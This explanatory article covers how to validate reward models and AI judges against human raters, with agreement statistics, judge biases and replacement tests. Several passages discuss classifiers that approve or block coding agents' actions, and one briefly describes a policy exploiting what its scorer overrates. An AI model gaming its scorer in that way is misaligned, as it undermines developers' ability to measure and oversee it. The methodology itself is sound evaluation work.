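# When to trust a reward model or AI judge in place of human judgement

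## What does it mean for a model to stand in for human judgement?

Developers of AI systems constantly need to judge whether an output is good, for example whether a summary is accurate, which of two answers is more helpful, or whether a coding agent should run the command it proposes. People used to make nearly all of these judgements, but models now make many of them. A *reward model* is a model trained on human preferences to give an output a numerical score. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to grade, compare or approve outputs or actions. Both stand in for *raters*, the people whose judgement they should reproduce. The *policy* is the model whose outputs they score or that they help to train.

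Some outputs don't need a model to stand in for human judgement, because a program can check a sum or run tests on a piece of code. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mathematics and code, which offer ground-truth signals for training, from general requests, which lack those signals and still depend on learned scores. A learned score can track human judgement closely on one kind of material and diverge from it on another.

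### Cost, speed and volume

The most obvious reason to replace human raters with a model is price. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, human raters labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or 8.3 cents each. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole pool of 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Harder judgements take people longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Wang and colleagues trained one of their reward models on 273,000 pairs of answers. At that rate, people would need nearly 32,000 hours to compare that many pairs.

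Some of the money spent on human labour is also wasted. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models work out whether "they" means one person or several, puts the nominal price of crowdworkers at $40.98 per 100 examples. The effective price was $93.33, because the researchers paid every worker but could use only some of the responses. The same study warns against taking the price of model calls at face value, since AI companies currently sell them at a considerable loss. The saving from using models is large today, but the published ratios may change.

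Volume is a separate problem that money alone does not solve. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, observed that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly check. Approving an agent's actions one at a time has the same problem. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, of which 720 reached beyond the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent normally works. Manual approval would have interrupted a person for each of the 720, while review by a second model did so for three.

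### Three uses

Developers use these stand-ins to measure systems, decide individual cases and supply the training signal. A mistake does more harm in some of these uses than in others.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential early paper, used strong language models for measurement by having them compare chatbots' answers. The models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Ranking two chatbots depends on an average over many answers, so errors that affect both chatbots equally have little effect on the ranking.

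When a judge decides single cases, its errors no longer cancel out. If it wrongly approves a deletion, its accuracy on other cases doesn't undo it. Codex's reviewer decides single cases, and so does the classifier that approves or blocks each proposed action in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

A developer can use the scores to train a model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a language model to score each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, then trains both reward models and chat models on the resulting preferences. A policy trained this way can learn to produce whatever the scorer overrates, which is called overoptimisation.

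*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly different list of uses: evaluating performance, improving models and constructing data. Approving single actions, which coding agents have since made routine, doesn't clearly fit any of these.

### How a reward model learns from choices

People often find it easier to compare two outputs than to specify what a good one would be, so raters see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer then takes a language model, adds a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into a single number, and trains the combined model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones.

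The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of a score, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

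Suppose answer A scores 2.5 and answer B scores 1.5. Then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted probability is 1/1.37, so the reward model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would choose A. Training penalises each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training lowers the average penalty over all comparisons.

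The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 12.5 and 11.5 would give the same 73% as scores of 2.5 and 1.5. A score of 2.5 therefore means only that an answer is better than one to the same prompt that scored 1.5, and both may be poor. Anyone who wants to release every answer above a fixed score has to check separately how good answers with that score are.

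The comparisons also leave out information. A rater may weigh correctness against tone and safety, but the model receives only the final choice, as Oprea and Bâra (2026) explain in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. They fitted ten language models to a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. None of the models reached 0.74 from text alone on a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best reached 0.84 when four explicit features were added (length, signs of refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt).

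Disagreement among raters disappears in much the same way. Wang and colleagues cite only about 63% agreement between raters on the same kind of data. If 70 raters in 100 choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores of A and B is about 0.85, whether all the raters lean slightly towards A or two camps firmly disagree.

### How an AI judge differs

A developer can set up an AI judge by writing an instruction, without first fitting the model to human choices. In the 2023 chatbot study, the instruction was to act impartially, consider factors such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and disregard the length and order of the answers. The model then had to give a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. Its standards come from this instruction and from what it learned in training.

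The instruction may include a rubric, a written list of criteria. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge marks each criterion separately and a rule combines the marks, for example by taking a weighted sum or letting a safety failure override the other marks. An AI judge can be given a new question by changing the prompt, whereas a reward model would need new comparisons. But the model may not apply the criteria as written. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which language models used their own interpretations of the criteria and conflated qualities such as fluency and relevance.

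A reward model can also learn from comparisons made by an AI judge, as in the ActiveUltraFeedback pipeline. Such a reward model is one step further removed from people, and it can learn the judge's departures from their preferences.

### Three gaps

A model that stands in for human judgement can go wrong because it doesn't match its raters' judgements, because of who the raters are, or because the raters are mistaken. One experiment on Claude Code involves all three problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

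Anthropic's counts imply that the classifier and the testers gave the same verdict on only 247 of the 1,053 commands, so the classifier failed as a copy of the testers' clicks.

Those raters also differ from the people whose judgement matters, because they were testers working in an environment set up for the study, with nothing of their own at stake. An engineer protecting a production database might check more carefully, or might be just as tired of clicking. We can't tell which from the experiment.

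The gap between stated judgement and what is true or good is the one that makes the classifier's disagreement welcome. The commands were dangerous by construction, so a tester who approved one was wrong, and a judge trained to reproduce those approvals would have learned to approve dangerous commands. (This is a company's test of its own product, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the figure needs a rate of false alarms beside it.)

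Closing one gap can therefore widen another, so the remedy depends on which gap is causing the problem. In medicine, how safe a system appears depends partly on whose standard is used. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four AI judges with two clinicians on 50 responses and found that all four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

Human votes may also reward something other than quality. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the question set of the 2023 chatbot study. A judge can therefore agree with many of those votes without assessing what an answer says. The voters may still have judged content, since better answers may tend to look different from worse ones.

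### Reliability and validity

A judge needs both *reliability* and *validity*, two terms from measurement theory, the part of social science concerned with turning concepts into numbers. Reliability means that the same judge returns the same verdict when given the same case again, while validity means that it measures the intended thing. Chehbouni and colleagues connect random error with a lack of reliability and systematic error with a lack of validity. Chen and colleagues give the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless for measuring temperature.

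Real judges can come close to that. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people and two small open models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. One of the models, LLaMA-3-8B, gave 97.3% of the answers the same score on all three attempts. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average human score, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none. The human raters agreed closely with one another, with correlations averaging 0.967, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low figure. These are older models grading the output of a very weak one, so the numbers should not be applied to current judges, but the distinction between consistency and agreement with people still applies.

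Chen and colleagues tested for this directly by editing scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made a claim overreach its evidence, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. With seven judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts correctly stayed the same after 94.5% of the wording edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

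A stronger model does not necessarily help, because the fault may lie in the question it is asked. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system of cooperating agents. Its judge looked for any statement that contradicted the facts, so when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the report as the agent's own false statement. Three capable judges repeated the error when the researchers scored them in the same way.

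A developer also cannot establish a judge's validity from a statistic that uses no trusted labels. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) computed a standard consistency coefficient on an AI judge's verdicts and got 0.5223, while error-free verdicts gave 0.5231. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of test answers. Only comparison with correct labels revealed that the judge gave answers credit for 10.4% of the points they had left out.

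### The domain of reliability

A judge can thus be trusted only within its *domain of reliability*, the conditions under which tests have shown that it matches people well enough. These conditions include the class of content or action, the question asked, the rater population, the source of the outputs and what the judgements are used for. A change in any of them can take a judge outside its domain. The term "reliability" is a little misleading, because here it means agreement with people as well as consistency.

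How closely a model matches human judgement can depend on the question asked, even when everything else stays the same. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), people and AI judges rated the same 24 explanations of software failures. They largely agreed on whether an explanation gave the cause and helped with a repair, but agreed less on whether it was brief enough. The judges passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while people were stricter.

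The source of the outputs is easier to overlook. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could replace a human reviewer in grading answers to problems in German law. Measured against an expert's grades, the judge passed the test for solutions written by people and failed it for solutions written by language models. A developer who validated the judge on student work and then used it to grade chatbots would be using it outside the domain where it was validated, even if the prompt stayed the same.

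Zhu cites work by Landesberg showing that a judge's overall agreement with people can be a misleading guide to how well it picks the best of several candidate answers. A judge that has worked well for measurement will therefore not necessarily work well for selection.

Developers often report one average across ordinary and difficult cases, which can hide poor agreement on the difficult ones. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of ordinary cases, which make up nine tenths of the test, and on 45% of the difficult cases that make up the rest, its overall agreement is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If difficult cases later make up half of the material, the same judge agrees with people only 70% of the time.

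*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes a case of this kind from RewardBench 2, a public test for reward models. A judge passed overall, but on tasks about following precise instructions, its verdicts matched the benchmark's preferred answers in only 58 of 154 calls under the stricter scoring. This is a descriptive count against the benchmark's labels, without an independent human check.

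A judge's average agreement with people is least informative about rare cases. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests they see, so a judge that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time but never stop a command.

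## How is a judge checked against human raters?

To check a judge, a developer draws a sample of items and has the judge and several people label them independently. The developer measures how well the people agree with one another, then how well the judge agrees with them. The judge's result means little without the human baseline. If two qualified people agree on only 70% of the items, a judge that agrees with each of them 70% of the time may be as good as either.

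### Collecting the labels

The items used for the check should be a random sample of the material the judge will later grade. Developers often adjust a judge's prompt until it agrees with people on a set of items. They then need different items for the check, because the adjusted prompt may fit quirks of the first set.

Each item needs several human labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three raters, preferably experts or at least highly trained crowdworkers, and ask researchers to report the raters' expertise, training and instructions. With only two raters, a developer can see which of them the judge resembles more but has no consensus to compare it with. Raters should work alone and without seeing the judge's verdicts, since copying one another or the judge would inflate the agreement.

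The human raters and the judge should also work from the same instructions. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) gave every model they tested the task definition and the guidelines written for the human raters. If the guidelines tell people to ignore spelling and the judge's prompt doesn't mention it, a poor result may be due to the prompt.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

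kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a person and a judge agree on 85% of answers, and each calls 80% acceptable. If both guessed at those rates, they would both say "acceptable" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "unacceptable" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53. If each had called half of the answers acceptable, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

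Correcting for chance agreement matters most when problems are rare. If human raters call 950 of 1,000 items safe, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with them on 95% of items. Because its answer never varies, its chance agreement is also 95%, so its kappa is 0. A judge that catches 40 of the 50 unsafe items but flags 40 safe ones also agrees with the raters on 95% of items, and its kappa is 0.59.

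Kappa can also make a good judge look useless when the human labels don't vary. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes this problem in RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The standard software for loading the set always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always A. Observed and chance agreement are then identical whatever the judge answers, so every judge gets a kappa of zero. After the researchers shuffled the order, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore also report how often each label occurs.

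Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels given to the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In the example with 85% agreement, D_o is 15% and D_e is 32%, so alpha is also 0.53 (ignoring a small correction for sample size). Alpha can also be used with more than two raters, items that some raters skipped, and graded scales.

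### The grading scale

On a scale with more than two grades, the result depends on how the statistic treats small disagreements. In its basic form, kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 4. Alpha can instead weight disagreements by their size, for example by the squared difference between the two grades.

Suppose a person and a judge grade answers on a four-point scale. On half of the items, one gives a 1 and the other a 2, and on the rest, one gives a 3 and the other a 4. If any difference counts as a full disagreement, alpha is −0.33, which is worse than chance. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between grades, it averages 1 between the two grades on the same item and 2.5 between grades picked at random, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. Squared differences suit a developer who wants to know roughly how good an answer is, while counting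 every difference as a full disagreement suits one whose system treats a 2 and a 3 very differently.

Correlation, another common measure, ignores constant differences between the judge's scores and the human scores. A judge that scores every answer one point below the human score correlates perfectly with the human scores but never matches them. The one-point difference does no harm if the developer only uses the scores to rank answers, but it does if the developer releases every answer above a fixed score. Calderon and colleagues suggest converting both sets of scores into ranks before comparing them when only the order matters.

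### Results for 21 judges

Norman and colleagues show how much a judge's measured performance can depend on the choice of statistic and test set. In March and April 2026 they tested 21 models from nine providers on three public sets. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, labelled by experts who could also declare a tie, 350 JudgeBench items with objectively correct answers, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. Every model judged each item once, and judged the MT-Bench pairs in both orders. Most models also judged the MT-Bench and JudgeBench items three to five times, to measure how consistent their verdicts were. In total the models made about 541,000 judgements. The researchers switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better with it.

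| Test set | Raw agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10.2 points |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for every judge. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, can account for only part of this gap. With three equally common labels, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but the paper reports about 0.48. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out items that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. At the same chance level, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, so the judges seem to have agreed with people about 85% of the time only where people had a clear preference.

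The best AI judges seem to agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, so their disagreements with experts don't necessarily make them poor judges. Calderon and colleagues report that experts who labelled a smaller sample of MT-Bench agreed with one another 66% of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.49. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

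The judges differed far more on JudgeBench, where each item has a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on all three sets. Norman and colleagues therefore advise developers to test a judge on at least one set that measures preference and one that measures correctness.

Some of the changes in rank are noise. The judges ranked 5th and 15th on MT-Bench have kappas of 0.465 and 0.435, and a single kappa on that many items has a margin of error of about 0.03. The gap on JudgeBench between Llama's kappa of 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.88 is too large to be noise.

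### Biases that agreement can hide

An agreement statistic doesn't show why a judge disagrees with human raters. To find out, developers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether it does.

The order of two answers is the easiest thing to change. A judge with position bias favours an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from half, choosing one position in about 69% of comparisons. It also had the highest repeatability in the study, at 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

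The bias can vary widely between models from the same company. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 percentage points from 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 0.2 points from it. A developer who switches to a cheaper version of the same judge should run the test again.

An average over all pairs can also hide the problem. MiniMax M2.7 was only 2 points from half, but it changed its verdict on 18% of the MT-Bench pairs when the answers swapped places, almost as often as Qwen 3 8B. Its changes favoured the first position about as often as the second, so they cancelled out in the average. Some of the changes may have been ordinary variation, since this judge's verdicts were also less repeatable. Norman and colleagues propose a limit of 0.10 on the average measure, which this judge would easily meet. A developer who relies on single verdicts should look at the share that change when the answers are swapped.

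Many judges are more sensitive to the order of the answers when the material is harder. When the order was swapped, GPT-4o-mini changed 13% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on the harder JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed fewer than 4% on both. A common remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and accept a verdict only if both runs agree. This doubles the number of judge calls, and the developer must still decide what to do with the pairs where the verdicts differ.

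Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues measured it as the correlation between the difference in two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict, and found values below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Studies from 2023 had found strong length effects, but Norman and colleagues used only one instruction and one measure, and they warn against assuming that the bias has gone. A correlation across naturally occurring pairs also doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality, because the longer answer may be better or worse. A more direct test would be to pad an answer with empty sentences and see whether its score rises.

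A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs, or those of closely related models, more highly than people do. Norman and colleagues didn't measure this, but they cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng which reported that language models recognise and favour their own writing. A high score alone doesn't prove the bias, because the model may have written the better answer. The developer has to compare the judge's scores with human scores, separately for the judge's own outputs and for those of other models. If the judge scores its own outputs half a point higher than people do, and other models' outputs no higher than people do, the difference is self-preference.

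### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics settles whether a judge can take a person's place. No general rule makes a kappa of 0.5 or 0.7 high enough, and individual people don't match the majority perfectly either. Calderon and colleagues devised the alternative annotator test to compare the judge with each human rater in turn:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater set aside. For numerical scores, use the distance between scores.
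2. Credit the judge with the item if its share is at least as high as the rater's, and credit the rater if the reverse holds. A tie credits both.
3. Average the credits over all items, and use a t-test to check whether the judge's average is higher than the rater's average minus a margin.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for making several comparisons. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

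Suppose three experts label an item A, A and B, and the judge says A. If we set aside the third expert, the judge matches both remaining experts and the third expert matches neither, so only the judge gets credit. If we set aside the first expert instead, the judge and the first expert each match one of the remaining two, so both get credit.

The margin accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The choice of margin can decide the result. If the judge earns credit on 78 of 100 items and the rater on 83, the difference is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. The difference is clearly below 0.2, so the judge passes if the rater is an expert. If the rater is a crowdworker, the margin is 0.1, and the judge fails because the same data are inconclusive.

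Judges that replace experts therefore get the largest margin, because experts cost the most. But developers often hire experts because mistakes on the task are serious, which would be a reason for a smaller margin. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that a researcher can justify, and list the seriousness of mistakes among the factors to consider. In their experiments, almost every model failed with margins below 0.05 and almost every model passed with margins above 0.3, so a developer should choose the margin before seeing the results.

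The researchers tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with at least one prompt. The results on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that three experts rated from 1 to 5, show why each question needs its own test. All six models failed when the experts' four questions were combined and the prompt contained no examples. When the researchers separated the questions, most models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency.

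The failures on consistency arose largely because models used the grading scale differently from the experts. The experts gave the top mark 89% of the time, while most of the models gave it only about 30% of the time. Mistral-7B, a small open model, also gave mostly top marks and passed on consistency, but its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' scores. It may have passed largely by giving the usual mark, like the judge that always answers "safe". For such cases, Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

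A few examples in the prompt can correct a judge's use of the scale. When the researchers added four human-rated items, the models' scores followed the experts' pattern more closely. In repeated samples of 100 items, GPT-4o-mini succeeded against an average of 77% of the raters, up from none.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test needs raters who have each labelled a good number of the same items. Crowdsourced data often lack this, because each person labels a few items and leaves, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 did not meet the requirements of earlier tests. Their AltRA-Test only needs at least three human labels per item, from anyone. It works like this:

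1. Draw a random sample from the items, as large as the original set, allowing repeats.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random. This gives a panel made up only of people.
3. Make a mixed panel by replacing one of the three labels with the judge's label.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels, subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add a margin.
5. Repeat the whole procedure several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero even at the 5th percentile.

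This repeated resampling, called a bootstrap, shows how much the result depends on which items and labels happened to be in the sample.

The margin is 10% of the human disagreement, or 0.1 × (1 − human alpha). If people reach an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel must stay reliably above 0.56. If they reach 0.90, the margin is 0.01. The test is therefore more lenient on subjective questions, where people disagree more.

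The formula also shows how much worse than a person the judge may be. Each mixed panel contains three pairs of labels, and the judge's label belongs to two of them. Write d_H for the rate at which people disagree with one another and d_J for the rate at which the judge disagrees with people. If the judge and people use each label equally often, the condition is:

(2/3) × (d_J − d_H) < 0.1 × d_H, which gives d_J < 1.15 × d_H

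The judge may disagree with people up to 15% more often than people disagree with one another. If two people disagree on 20% of items, the judge's rate of disagreement with them must be below 23%.

Omar and colleagues ran the test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could process every kind of material, so the test covered 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asked the model to reason before answering, 71 pairs passed (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair, 95 passed (47%). The higher figure is probably optimistic, because each pair had up to five chances to pass on the same items. A developer who picks a prompt this way should confirm the result on new items.

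Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments or the severity of hate speech. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most successful model, failed on 4 of the 20 datasets with every prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the panel that included the judge agreed more closely than the all-human panel, so the judge agreed with the other raters more than a typical human rater did.

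Passing depends on agreement with human raters, who can be wrong. Omar and colleagues could compare passing with accuracy on one image dataset with known correct labels, where people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence for the test on questions with a clear answer that most people get right, but it doesn't cover questions on which people make the same mistake.

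The test is also uninformative when human raters barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

A judge that passes against a mixed group of raters may still disagree with some subgroups. On a dataset of conversations rated for safety, four models passed the test against all 123 raters pooled together. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed separate tests against each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. The other three failed narrowly, and a model is more likely to fail by chance in 13 tests than in one, so the failures are a reason to collect more labels from those groups rather than proof of bias against them.

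Both tests compare the judge with one typical rater. If a developer has been using the majority vote of three people, passing them doesn't show that the judge is as good as that vote, because a majority vote removes some individual errors.

### How many items are enough?

Any agreement figure from a sample is uncertain. For raw agreement p on n items, a 95% confidence interval is approximately:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

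With 85% agreement on 100 items, the interval runs from 78% to 92%. Kappa is less certain because its formula divides by one minus the agreement expected by chance. For the earlier example's kappa of 0.53, the interval is roughly 0.31 to 0.75 with 100 items and 0.46 to 0.60 with 1,000. These figures assume the items are independent. If many come from the same few conversations, the true uncertainty is larger, and a bootstrap should resample whole conversations.

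About 100 items are often enough to test whether a judge can replace human raters. The judge and the people label the same items, so an unusually hard sample affects both. The test also measures ordinary disagreement, which occurs on many items even in a small sample, and it allows a margin. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, AltRA-Test accepted a judge that was better than the human raters 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% of the time with 200. It accepted a worse judge less than 5% of the time. In their real data, judges that passed with 300 items would typically have passed with about 110.

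That last figure covers only judges that eventually passed, so a failure with 100 items may mean that the sample was too small. Omar and colleagues found that questions need more items if they have only two possible labels or few human labels per item. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, judges that could pass usually did so with fewer than 100 items at a margin of 0.2, but needed 100 to 150 at a margin of 0.1.

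Measuring the rate of rare but serious errors takes far larger samples. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a dangerous action with probability p. The chance that it makes no such error in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A judge with no errors in 100 cases could still have an error rate of about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 cases with no errors.

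Only cases where the error could occur count towards n. If 1% of actions are dangerous, a random sample of 100 contains about one dangerous action, which is too few to estimate how often the judge misses them. Finding 300 dangerous actions would require sampling about 30,000 actions at random. Developers therefore have to search for dangerous cases or construct them, as Anthropic did for Claude Code's auto mode. With 1,053 planted commands, the 95% interval around the classifier's 89% result runs from about 87% to 91%. The interval would be wider if the same few commands came up many times.

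A test set with extra dangerous cases doesn't match the mix of cases the judge will meet in use, so overall agreement and kappa measured on that set don't apply to actual use. The developer should report the share of dangerous cases the judge missed, and measure false alarms separately on a random sample of ordinary cases. If 99% of actions are safe and the judge blocks 2% of those, it will block about 20 safe actions in every 1,000, while only 10 in every 1,000 are dangerous.

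## What if the human raters disagree or are wrong?

A judge can score badly against human raters because the raters disagree with one another or because they agree on a wrong answer, so a low score doesn't prove that the judge is bad. A developer has to find out why the raters disagree, or who is right, before deciding what to change.

### Four causes of disagreement

Raters sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items from abstracts and agreed on fewer than half (kappa 0.17). The researchers concluded that they had to rewrite the question with criteria that raters could check and fewer labels, and that people should agree well enough with one another before anyone scores a judge against them. Narrower questions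 seem to help. When 22 annotators recorded facts about datasets for *CroissantMiner* (2026), they agreed more on fields that constrained the answer than on open-ended ones.

Careless raters add disagreement even when the question is clear, and the remedy is to improve the rating. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project that trained language models on human choices, the contractor Scale AI hid test items among the real ones. Trusted raters had already agreed on the answers, and freelancers who did badly on the test items lost the work. Other projects test people before they start. The 32 annotators for *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, each had to score at least 95% on 100 practice items.

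Raters may also lack the expertise to see what is wrong with an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how to find a generator of a group of integers, which is a number whose powers produce the whole group. One answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A mathematician would reject that answer, but someone else might prefer it because it reads well. Reading more carefully wouldn't help that person much, so the developer needs different raters.

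People can also understand a question and still want different things from the answer. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters disagreed about whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better. People can also disagree because their values differ, such as when one answer lists acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other says that none are acceptable. In such cases the developer should stop treating one answer as correct.

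Differences of taste seem to be common. Zhang and colleagues examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets of about 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers, with several raters per pair. Raters had conflicting preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In a sample of these conflicts, the length of the answers played a part in 38% of cases from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2, an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in 14% and 24%. A conflict could have more than one cause. The researchers identified the causes by analysing the pairs, and because almost any two answers differ in style, they may have mistaken some careless ratings for differences of taste.

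A developer can get better evidence by showing raters the same items again a few weeks later. Careless raters will often contradict themselves, while people with settled tastes will mostly repeat their choices. Raters can also report when they are unsure. In *VeriTrail* (2025), which tests ways to detect unsupported claims in generated text, agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha) fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one rater had reported uncertainty.

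Discussion can help too. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries on their own agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of the pairs they discussed. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises caution about the 95% figure. One reason is that people may give way in a discussion without changing their minds.

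The causes of disagreement can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways. Rewriting the text might then remove what looked like a conflict of values.

### Agreement in early preference data

The raters whose choices trained the first reward models for language often disagreed. The table shows how often two people made the same choice in the 2019 and 2020 projects.

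| Task | Options | Two raters | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive story continuation (2019) | 4 | 38% | 62% |
| Best summary of a Reddit post (2019) | 4 | 46% | 61% |
| Better summary of a Reddit post (2020) | 2 | 72% | 73% |

After correction for chance, agreement between raters on summaries was about 0.28 in 2019 and 0.44 in 2020. The correction matters because two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two. The 2020 researchers hired their own raters, paid them by the hour, discussed difficult cases with them and dismissed the weakest. This may have improved agreement, but the summaries also changed, and the researchers left out pairs on which someone had no preference.

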